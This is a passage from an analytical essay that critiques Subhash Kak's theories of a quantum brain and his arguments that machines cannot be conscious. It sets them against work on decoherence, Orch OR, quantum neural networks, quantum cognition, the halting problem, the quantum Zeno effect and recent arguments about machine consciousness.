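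Litt and colleagues also make a weaker argument. They note that microtubules occur throughout the plant and animal kingdoms, and ask whether carrots and rutabagas also perform quantum computation. But plants have ion channels too, and neurons still use theirs for something that plants do not. However, Orch OR lacks an account of what neurons do differently with their microtubules.

Hameroff replied in *The brain is both neurocomputer and quantum computer* that neural and quantum computing are compatible. He also questioned whether ordinary neural signals can explain synchronised gamma waves, fast electrical rhythms that some researchers associate with consciousness. Kak had made a similar argument about synchrony in 2000.

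Experiments since then have given the microtubule theory some indirect support. Sana Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, found that rats given a drug that binds to microtubules took about 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under the anaesthetic isoflurane. This suggests that microtubules matter for anaesthesia, but the drug could work by changing transport inside cells, without any quantum computing. Nathan Babcock and colleagues (2024), in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, found that microtubules emit ultraviolet light more efficiently than separate tubulin molecules do, as one would expect if many molecules emit together. This is a quantum effect in a protein structure at room temperature, but it is far too brief to be the half-second state that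 Orch OR requires. By contrast, Sandro Donadi and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, ruled out one simple version of gravitational collapse because they found too little of the faint radiation it should produce. Penrose's own version does not specify how collapse unfolds, so it may not predict this radiation.

### Kak's restatement

Kak very likely knew of Tegmark's argument by 2000. According to the bibliography site dblp, he and the computer scientist Dan Ventura wrote the two-page opening piece for the October 2000 issue of *Information Sciences*. The same issue included a version of Tegmark's paper under the blunter title *Why the brain is probably not a quantum computer*.

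Kak's 2009 paper, "Another Look at Quantum Neural Computing", does not cite Tegmark but accepts his central point, that a large system's interactions with its environment and among its own parts destroy coherence. Kak proposed that the neural structure as a whole is a quantum system and that the wiring of the neurons is its classical trace, just as the stripes on the screen are the trace of a two-slit experiment. In his account, new experiences change the wiring as new photons change the stripes. He wrote that quantum neural computing is "not about finding quantum coherent processes within the neural structure", and he denied that the brain is a quantum computer that stores data in superpositions of 0 and 1.

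Kak's 1999 essay and 2000 paper both listed microtubule coherence in support of a quantum brain. He had only reported it as other researchers' claim, so he did not strictly contradict himself when he dropped it in 2009. He wrote then that the microtubule model had not found favour with researchers, and that even if it were true, the brain would still be a machine.

Kak did not put anything as definite in its place. He wrote that "virtual particles" associated with the brain's changing states support the quantum system. Physicists use virtual particles to calculate the forces between real ones, and those forces act in a laptop or a stone as much as in a brain. In the two-slit experiment, which he used as a comparison, closing one slit shows that the stripes come from interference, but he did not say what would correspond to closing a slit in the brain.

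### The inside-the-box view

To explain how a quantum whole could have a classical structure, Kak used what he called the "inside-the-box view", which he had proposed in different forms for several years. He imagined a proton in an interferometer. From outside, the proton takes both paths and then seems to jump to one result when measured. From inside, he suggested, there would be no division or jump, and the proton's quarks and gluons would adjust to keep its behaviour consistent. Similarly, an outside observer might see a brain respond at random to a stimulus, while someone able to follow its internal structure would see it reorganise itself and respond accordingly. Hebbian learning would be one of these inner adjustments.

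The proton is a poor model for this. If its internal structure adjusted differently on the two paths, it would record the path, and the interference would disappear. In 1998 Stephan Dürr, Thomas Nonn and Gerhard Rempe stored the path of atoms in the atoms' internal states, and the interference pattern vanished. If the adjustments were the same on both paths, they could not explain why the proton ended up in one place and not another. Kak conceded that looking from inside the proton may not be possible with present science and technology.

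Kak tried to count the possible reorganisations for a qubit a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. He reasoned that if a and b can each take n values and there are two possible results, there are 2n² cases, which he halved to n² because a and b constrain each other. But the constraint removes far more than half the cases. If a and b can each be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, only four of the 121 pairs satisfy a² + b² = 1: (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). Even with a correct count, we would not know which reorganisation happens in a given case or how likely it is.

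Kak's restated theory escapes Tegmark's objection, but only because he no longer claims that any particular superposition exists for decoherence to destroy. He admitted that testing a large system is "more troublesome" than testing a small one, and asked only for a consistent narrative to explain its output.

A theory can survive decoherence without giving up this much. The physicist Henry Stapp replied to Tegmark in a paper with the same title, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*, agreeing that decoherence wipes out the effects a quantum computer would need. His theory assumes strong decoherence and relies on another effect, in which rapidly repeated observation holds a system in one state. He proposed that mental effort sustains a pattern of brain activity this way. Most physicists do not accept the theory, but Stapp at least specifies what the quantum effect is and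 what it does.

### Recalling a memory from one neuron

The 2009 paper does contain one procedure that a reader can carry out. Kak wanted to show that a single neuron can bring back a memory that is spread over a whole network. Take the four-neuron network that stores (1, −1, 1, −1). Its weight matrix is

T = [0 −1 1 −1; −1 0 −1 1; 1 −1 0 −1; −1 1 −1 0],

and keeping only the entries below the diagonal gives

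B = [0 0 0 0; −1 0 0 0; 1 −1 0 0; −1 1 −1 0].

Set neuron 1 to 1 and let the activity spread to one neuron at a time, leaving earlier values unchanged:

- Neuron 2 receives −1 × 1 = −1, so it becomes −1.
- Neuron 3 receives (1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) = 2, so it becomes 1.
- Neuron 4 receives (−1 × 1) + (1 × −1) + (−1 × 1) = −3, so it becomes −1.

The network has recovered the whole memory. Starting neuron 1 at −1 gives the same pattern with every sign reversed.

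With more memories, the starting point matters. Suppose the network also stores (1, 1, −1, −1). Starting neuron 1 at 1 now always recovers this second memory, because neuron 2 receives a total input of zero and Kak's rule turns zero into 1. To recover the first memory, one can start neuron 2 at −1 and let the activity spread to neurons 3, 1 and 4 in that order. Kak proposed that the distances between neurons determine the order.

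This is a neat model of recall, and every step is classical and simple enough to do by hand. The paper gives no comparable procedure for its quantum language, with starting values, a rule and a result to check.

### Quantum neural networks after 1995

Machine learning researchers kept Kak's combination of quantum theory and neural networks but dropped his claim about the brain. Schuld, Sinayskiy and Petruccione (2014), in *The quest for a Quantum Neural Network*, credited him with some of the first ideas in the field. They also wrote that quantum neural networks are not meant to explain how the brain works, and that quantum effects probably play no part in it because of decoherence.

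Most of the proposals Schuld and colleagues reviewed replace each neuron with a qubit, which they called a "quron", whose two states stand for resting and firing. But a neural network has to forget differences between its starting states. In the four-neuron network with one memory, both the correct pattern and the pattern with its first value wrong end up as (1, −1, 1, −1). The operations of a standard quantum computer are reversible, so they can't turn two distinguishable states into the same state. Measuring the qubits at every step would get around this, but it would also destroy the superpositions and leave an ordinary network with some randomness. Schuld and colleagues required a model to recall the nearest stored pattern, use some real mechanism of neural networks and depend on quantum effects. No existing proposal met all three requirements. They suggested using controlled contact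 with an environment to do the forgetting.

Much of the later work instead used quantum circuits with adjustable settings, which an ordinary computer tunes to reduce the circuit's errors. In 2018, Jarrod McClean and colleagues showed that in large, randomly initialised circuits, the effect of changing any one setting usually shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows, until it is too small to guide the tuning. Marco Cerezo and colleagues, in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (2025), argued that many of the designs that avoid this problem are simple enough for a classical computer to simulate, sometimes with initial data from a quantum device.

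Spiropulu and Neven (2026) are more hopeful. In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, they expect AI with access to quantum computers to improve sensing, simulate complex natural phenomena and solve some mathematical problems that classical computers cannot. If they are right, this would justify Kak's 1999 hope that quantum computing would help AI, but not his claim about brains.

### Quantum cognition

Psychologists have had more success with the mathematics of quantum theory than Kak did, and they usually make no claim about the physics of the brain. Their models represent a person's opinion as an arrow and each question as a set of axes. Answering a question turns the arrow to the axis for that answer, so the answer to one question affects the answer to the next.

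For example, suppose the "yes" axis for question A is 30 degrees from the arrow, and the "yes" axis for question B is 60 degrees from the arrow on the same side. The probability of each answer is the squared cosine of the angle. If A comes first, the probability of two yeses is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. If B comes first, it is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%. But the probability that the two answers differ is 25% in either order, and the models predict that order won't affect this probability at any angles.

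Zheng Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Context effects produced by question orders reveal quantum nature of human judgments*, tested the prediction on 70 national surveys. One of them, a 1997 Gallup poll, asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. Among those who answered yes or no to both questions, 53% called Clinton honest when his name came first and 59% when it came second. For Gore, the figures were 76% and 67%. But the share who gave different answers for the two men was about 22% in both orders, as the models predict. This equality held in nearly all of the surveys, and the prediction required no fitting to the data.

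The simplest models fail a further test. In my two-question example, someone who has just said yes to A has a 75% chance of saying yes to B, and vice versa. Thomas Boyer-Kassem and colleagues (2016), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, showed that this symmetry must hold whenever each answer has a single axis, and that most of the survey data violate it. In the Gallup poll, 92% of those who had just called Clinton honest said the same of Gore, but only 74% of those who had just called Gore honest said the same of Clinton. Models that give each answer several axes can avoid this problem but are harder to test. David Kellen and colleagues showed in 2018 that classical models can also produce the equality.

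Even if quantum cognition succeeded completely, it would do little to support Kak's theory, because its calculations need only ordinary arithmetic, which classical neurons could carry out or approximate. Both approaches describe the mind as a state that changes when something "measures" it, but in quantum cognition, Wang and colleagues derived a number from that idea and compared it with data, a test that Kak's theory lacks.

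### Kak's place in consciousness studies

In *A landscape of consciousness* (2024), the writer and broadcaster Robert Lawrence Kuhn sorted more than 200 theories of consciousness into groups ranging from materialism to idealism, the view that consciousness is the basic reality. He has a separate group for quantum theories, which includes Orch OR, but he put Kak under idealism. This fits the direction of Kak's 2009 paper, where he wrote that conscious states can stay "coherent" across different people, as in coordinated social behaviour, and that this points to a universal function beyond any single brain. But people coordinate by seeing and talking to one another, which has nothing to do with the coherence that physicists measure.

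Kak would therefore also gain little if experiments confirmed Orch OR. They would show that quantum effects matter in the brain, but he had already said that the brain would still be a machine with such effects. If idealism proved correct, that wouldn't support the quantum part of his theory either, because an idealist can hold that consciousness is fundamental whether physics is classical or quantum.

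Direct criticism of Kak is scarce. Litt and colleagues listed him among the researchers who think quantum effects are crucial to the mind. They cited his own doubts about quantum error correction, suggesting that if he thought the methods unrealistic for engineers, it was implausible that evolution had found them. Their argument concerned physical processes in the brain, and they acknowledged that they did not expect it to persuade anyone who believes consciousness is not physical. Critics of quantum theories of the mind in general have concentrated on those with more definite mechanisms than Kak's. In his 2012 talk *Quantum information and the Brain*, Aaronson pointed to "huge conceptual and experimental problems" with most concrete proposals, but thought that some role for quantum mechanics in cognition was not yet excluded.

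## From the quantum brain to the claim that machines cannot be conscious

In 1999 Kak thought that quantum computers might be conscious, and that nobody could know until engineers had built them. By 2023, though his views had not moved steadily in that direction, he held that no machine could be conscious, because consciousness is not physical.

### How Kak's position changed

In 2005 Kak wrote that conscious machines, if anyone created them, "would be living machines", meaning variations on the forms of life we know. In 2009 he wrote, "Computers, no matter how complex, will never be conscious", and presented this as a consequence of the brain being both classical and quantum. But he also held that quantum theory applies to everything, which would give a computer a quantum side too. He did not explain why only the brain's quantum side is accompanied by consciousness.

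In *The Limits to Machine Consciousness*, Kak (2017) gave up the quantum explanation. He wrote that quantum mechanics might play a role in the brain, but that there is "no reason to assume that it throws any light" on consciousness. He attributed the opposite view to "others", citing two works, one of them his own 2000 paper. He was less strict about machines than in 2009. He suggested that consciousness may depend on a self-organising structure that perhaps only biological machines can have. If so, engineers might one day build new biological structures that are conscious.

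Kak's position was still unsettled in early 2019, as two interviews show. In Dutfield (2019), *Can we create consciousness?*, Kak called DNA-based systems the "best bet" for conscious machines and said that the quantum computers then planned were almost certainly the wrong design. Less than three weeks later, in Neelakandan (2019), *‘C’ For Consciousness*, he said that "even a quantum machine will not explain freedom" and that consciousness is not related to any process, because it is not material. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if consciousness is unrelated to any process, DNA-based systems are no more likely to be conscious than silicon ones.

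In the 2023 paper on what he called no-go theorems, Kak concluded that machine consciousness is unattainable. This seems to rule out consciousness in the engineered organisms of 2017 as well, unless they do not count as machines.

Over the same years Kak greatly raised his estimate of what machines can do. In 2005 he wrote that machines could never perform as well as animals. In 2017 he accepted that they can replicate any cognitive task that does not depend on awareness, and expected them to replace people in a huge variety of jobs. He made an exception for creativity, or at least for a kind that does not build on earlier examples, though he admitted that people often stop calling something creative once they can explain it. By 2025 he seemed to have dropped this exception. NDTV's *AI May Reduce World Population To 100 Million By 2300, Expert Warns* quoted him as saying that computers and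 robots will never be conscious but "will be doing literally all that we do".

This makes the theory harder to test. In 2000 Kak inferred that brains have something special from tasks that machines could not do, and engineers could test that inference by building better machines. If a machine without consciousness can do everything a person does, its performance is no longer evidence either way, and Kak's case has to rest on arguments about consciousness itself.

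### Big-C and little-C consciousness

Kak uses "little-C consciousness" to mean what the brain's activity produces. In 2017 he called it an epiphenomenon, a by-product with no effects of its own. In his view, big-C consciousness exists independently of matter, and a person experiences it through the brain. He told Neelakandan that if consciousness is the sun, the mind is the moon. Little-C consciousness only goes over what has already happened. A person's freedom, which Kak described as a break in the chain of causes, comes from big-C consciousness.

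Kak took the distinction from Indian philosophy. He identified big-C with the ātman, or self. In the tradition of the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, the ātman is separate from physical reality. He associated little-C with the Buddhist view that consciousness is fleeting and that nobody has a permanent self. He conceded that the two traditions recommend almost the same practices, and that one could tell big-C from little-C only by finding something that little-C could not explain.

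His main candidate was creative discovery. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan said that some of his formulas came to him in dreams, and Kak thought that no account of the mind as a product of the brain could explain this. But Ramanujan had spent most of his waking hours on mathematics for years. Ideas that arrive in a dream after such work suggest that the brain goes on working outside awareness, as Kak's own theory of hidden agents would predict. Kak also pointed to numerical coincidences in the history of science that he thought were almost impossible by chance, but calculating the odds would also require counting all the old numbers that match nothing.

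The distinction changed how Kak interpreted Libet's timing experiments. In 1997 he had used them to argue that consciousness is more than a by-product of the brain. In 2019 he agreed with Neelakandan that the experiments concern little-C, the kind of consciousness that is a by-product.

Kak uses Erwin Schrödinger, who published the central equation of quantum mechanics in 1926, to connect physics with the Vedas. Schrödinger admired the Upanishads, the philosophical texts that conclude the Vedas, and argued that there is only one consciousness. In a passage Kak quoted in 2017, he said that people never experience consciousness in the plural. That is true, but people also experience only one body as their own, and there are billions of bodies. Schrödinger's other argument, which Kak quoted in 2005, was that many separate minds arrive at one shared world, and that the only credible explanation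 is that the minds are one. A simpler explanation is that one world exists and acts on all of them, just as several cameras in one street record the same traffic.

Kak also told Neelakandan that Schrödinger credited the Upanishads with the idea of superposition. But physicists were adding waves together long before 1926, and in his papers on wave mechanics Schrödinger credited Louis de Broglie's work on matter waves.

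Schrödinger is also an awkward ally for Kak because his one universal mind needed no break in the chain of causes, while Kak's does. In the epilogue to *What Is Life?*, Schrödinger started from the premise that his body works as a pure mechanism, according to the laws of nature. He also knew from experience that he directed its movements, and he concluded that his self must be whatever controls atoms according to those laws.

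### The halting argument

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure, H, existed, one could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D would run forever if the answer was yes and stop if it was no. When given its own text, D would therefore do the opposite of what H had answered. H would be wrong about D, so no such procedure can exist.

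In 2017, Kak informally defined consciousness as a privileged state that halts the mind's processes and registers their contents. People who are awake can enter this state at any time, whatever they were thinking about. Kak argued that a computer cannot halt in this way on arbitrary input, so consciousness is not computable. He repeated the argument for general readers in Live Science's *Why Computers Will Never Be Truly Conscious* (2019), where he wrote that Turing had shown that nobody can ever prove that any particular program could stop.

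Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, but it is still possible to prove this for particular programs. For example, anyone can prove that a program that adds two numbers and then ends will stop.

The larger mistake is to confuse predicting that a program will stop with stopping it. A laptop's operating system interrupts running programs many times a second, saves their state and switches to others, without determining whether any of them would ever finish. Laptops would already be conscious by Kak's definition, because this procedure halts a process at any point, whatever the process was doing, and registers its contents.

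People cannot solve the halting problem either. For example, a program could look for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. It would stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and for more than 250 years after Christian Goldbach proposed the conjecture in 1742, nobody could say whether it would. Kak wrote in 2019 that certainty about being able to stop a train of thought is part of being conscious, but this ability is unreliable, as when a tune gets stuck in someone's head.

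Turing's theorem also applies to quantum computers, because they can compute only functions that ordinary computers can, as Deutsch showed. So if Kak's argument worked, it would also show that a quantum computer could not be conscious, and his earlier hope that quantum processing might explain consciousness would be mistaken.

At the end of the 2019 essay, Kak cited Zeki's conclusion that consciousness is not a unity and that each brain has many consciousnesses, spread over time and space. Kak took this as support for his claim that machines cannot be conscious, arguing that a finite computer could never handle this limitless capacity. But Zeki's "many" does not mean "limitless", and two years earlier Kak had relied on Schrödinger's claim that consciousness is always singular.

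### The quantum Zeno effect

If consciousness is not physical, it needs some way to affect the brain. Otherwise it would make no difference to what people do, including what they say about being conscious. Kak proposes that it acts through the quantum Zeno effect. Baidyanath Misra and George Sudarshan named the effect in 1977 after Zeno's paradox of the arrow, which never seems to move at any single instant. Stapp's theory of mental effort also relies on this effect.

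Take a qubit that starts in |0⟩ and turns steadily through a quarter turn, 90 degrees, to |1⟩. Left alone, it is certain to end in |1⟩. Now measure it N times at equal intervals. It turns by 90°/N between measurements, so the first one finds it still in |0⟩ with probability cos²(90°/N). That result also puts it back exactly in |0⟩, and the turn has to begin again. The probability that every measurement finds it in |0⟩ is

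[cos²(90°/N)]ᴺ,

which is 0 for N = 1, 0.78 for N = 10 and 0.98 for N = 100. Kak's 1998 row of polarisation rotators, with every filter in place, is the case N = 3, and the formula gives the same 27/64, or 0.42. By changing the kind of measurement slightly each time, an experimenter can also steer the qubit to a chosen state.

Kak proposes that consciousness could guide matter by observing it. He wrote in 2017 that this would change the probabilities of outcomes without changing any physical law.

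The effect is real, but it does not need a conscious observer. Wayne Itano and colleagues demonstrated it in 1990 with about 5,000 beryllium ions. Radio waves lasting a quarter of a second would by themselves have moved nearly all the ions from one energy level to another. Short laser pulses during that time served as measurements, and when the researchers used 64 pulses, almost no ions moved. They counted the ions only at the end. Kak's apparatus uses polarising filters as the "observers".

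Kak might reply that a conscious being must eventually be involved, when someone reads the result. He argued that the orthodox Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, the approach of Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, puts consciousness in a different category from matter. But in *Physics and Philosophy*, which Kak cited for this interpretation, Heisenberg wrote that it does not matter whether the observer is an apparatus or a human being.

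The proposal also faces a dilemma. Laboratory measurements are physical interactions, such as scattering laser light off ions. If consciousness acts on neurons through a physical interaction, then an unconscious apparatus could do the same, and so could the water and ions that already surround every molecule in the brain. If consciousness acts without a physical interaction, the Zeno effect is not an example of what Kak has in mind, and he needs a new law of nature after all.

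He may have accepted something like a new law of physics. Closer To Truth's *Kak's Universal Consciousness* quotes a 2025 text in which he says that consciousness acts on matter by "modifying the probabilities associated with physical state transitions". If this means more than the ordinary effect of a measurement, events in the brain should occur at slightly different rates than quantum theory predicts. To make this a real prediction, he would need to specify how large the difference is and where to look for it, and he does neither in the quoted statement.

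Kak found a similar idea in the Vaiśeṣika Sūtra, an early text of one of the classical schools of Hindu philosophy. He reads its concept of samavāya, or inherence, to mean that consciousness influences the physical world by observation alone. Scholars more commonly understand samavāya as the relation that ties a quality to the thing that has it, or a whole to its parts, as a cloth inheres in its threads. The Vaiśeṣika school also held that there are many separate selves, which doesn't fit Kak's idea of a single universal consciousness.

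### The argument from nested observers

Kak's 2023 argument has two parts, the first of which is about free will. Kak associates consciousness with free will, but physics is usually taken to be causally closed, meaning that every physical event that has a cause has a physical cause. He argued that if the brain's complexity produced consciousness, it would also have to produce free choices, which causal closure rules out.

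Compatibilists, such as the philosophers David Hume and Daniel Dennett, would reject this. In their view, a choice is free if it comes from the person's own desires and reasoning, even if physical causes determine those, so causal closure does not threaten free will. Someone who finds compatibilism unconvincing can still separate consciousness from free will, because a being without free will could feel pain. Kak needs to show that consciousness requires a kind of freedom that breaks the chain of physical causes, which his opponents deny.

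In the second part, Kak imagined physical systems nested inside one another. He argued that even if the whole had agency, no observer could exist within it. Complex systems generally contain smaller complex systems, as a brain contains regions that contain circuits. If complexity were enough for consciousness, there would be conscious agents inside conscious agents, which Kak considered impossible. Since people are conscious, he concluded that consciousness must belong to a nonphysical dimension.

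A physical theory of consciousness can avoid nesting. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, measures how much a system's causal workings depend on its parts being connected as a whole. Its exclusion rule says that when conscious systems would overlap, only the one with the highest value is conscious. A brain could then be conscious while its individual circuits, and the crowd it belongs to, are not. Many researchers dispute the theory, and some find the exclusion rule arbitrary, but a proof that complexity cannot produce consciousness has to rule out such theories. In 2017 Kak had dismissed integrated information theory on the grounds that correlations among physical processes cannot be a source of awareness, which assumes the conclusion.

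Nesting is also not obviously impossible. It would be strange, but not contradictory, for part of a person's brain to have experiences of its own.

In a related argument from 2009, reproduced by Closer To Truth, Kak says that the self cannot be in one neuron, because a neuron is too simple to process everything a person knows. If the self were spread over a region of the brain, another self inside that region would have to take in the information that reaches it, and so on without end. But this assumes that information must always be presented to an inner self. If perceiving consists in the activity of the whole region, no second self is needed.

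Even if Kak is right that consciousness is not physical, it doesn't follow that machines cannot have it. On his view, consciousness somehow manifests itself through brains, which are physical, so he has to explain why it could not do so through a machine. The philosopher David Chalmers also thinks that physics does not account for consciousness, but he has argued that a silicon system organised in the same way as a brain would have the same experiences.

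### Two arguments that need no quantum brain

In *The case for neurons* (2024), Kleiner and Ludwig assume that consciousness is "dynamically relevant", meaning that it makes a difference to how a system's states change over time. Engineers design and test computer chips to carry out only the specified computation, and they eliminate or suppress anything that would alter it. So if consciousness would alter what a chip does, the design prevents it, and AI systems on today's chips cannot be conscious. Kak's belief that consciousness changes the probabilities of physical events would satisfy the assumption, so their theorem gives him a better argument against conscious computers than the halting problem does. The assumption is the weak point, because someone who thinks that consciousness is a certain kind of computation would say that it makes a difference as part of the program, without making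 the chip depart from its design.

In a December 2025 paper, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued that today's large language models are not conscious. He held that a scientific theory of consciousness must be non-trivial and that experiments must be able to prove it wrong. A language model whose weights no longer change has a fixed relation between input and output, so a much simpler system, such as an enormous lookup table, could in principle give the same answers. Hoel argued that no testable and non-trivial theory could count such a substitute as conscious, and that the language model is too close to it for such a theory to treat the two differently. The argument does not apply to people because they keep learning, so no fixed table stays equivalent to them. One objection is that a large enough table could list responses to every possible history of inputs, and so imitate a learner over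 a finite lifetime. Hoel's conclusion also assumes that a testable theory exists, but a system could be conscious even if no experiment could settle the matter. His emphasis on continual learning is close to what Kak called the reorganizational language of the brain, which ordinary computers can already model. Hoel's argument would not apply to a machine that kept learning, whether its hardware was classical or quantum.
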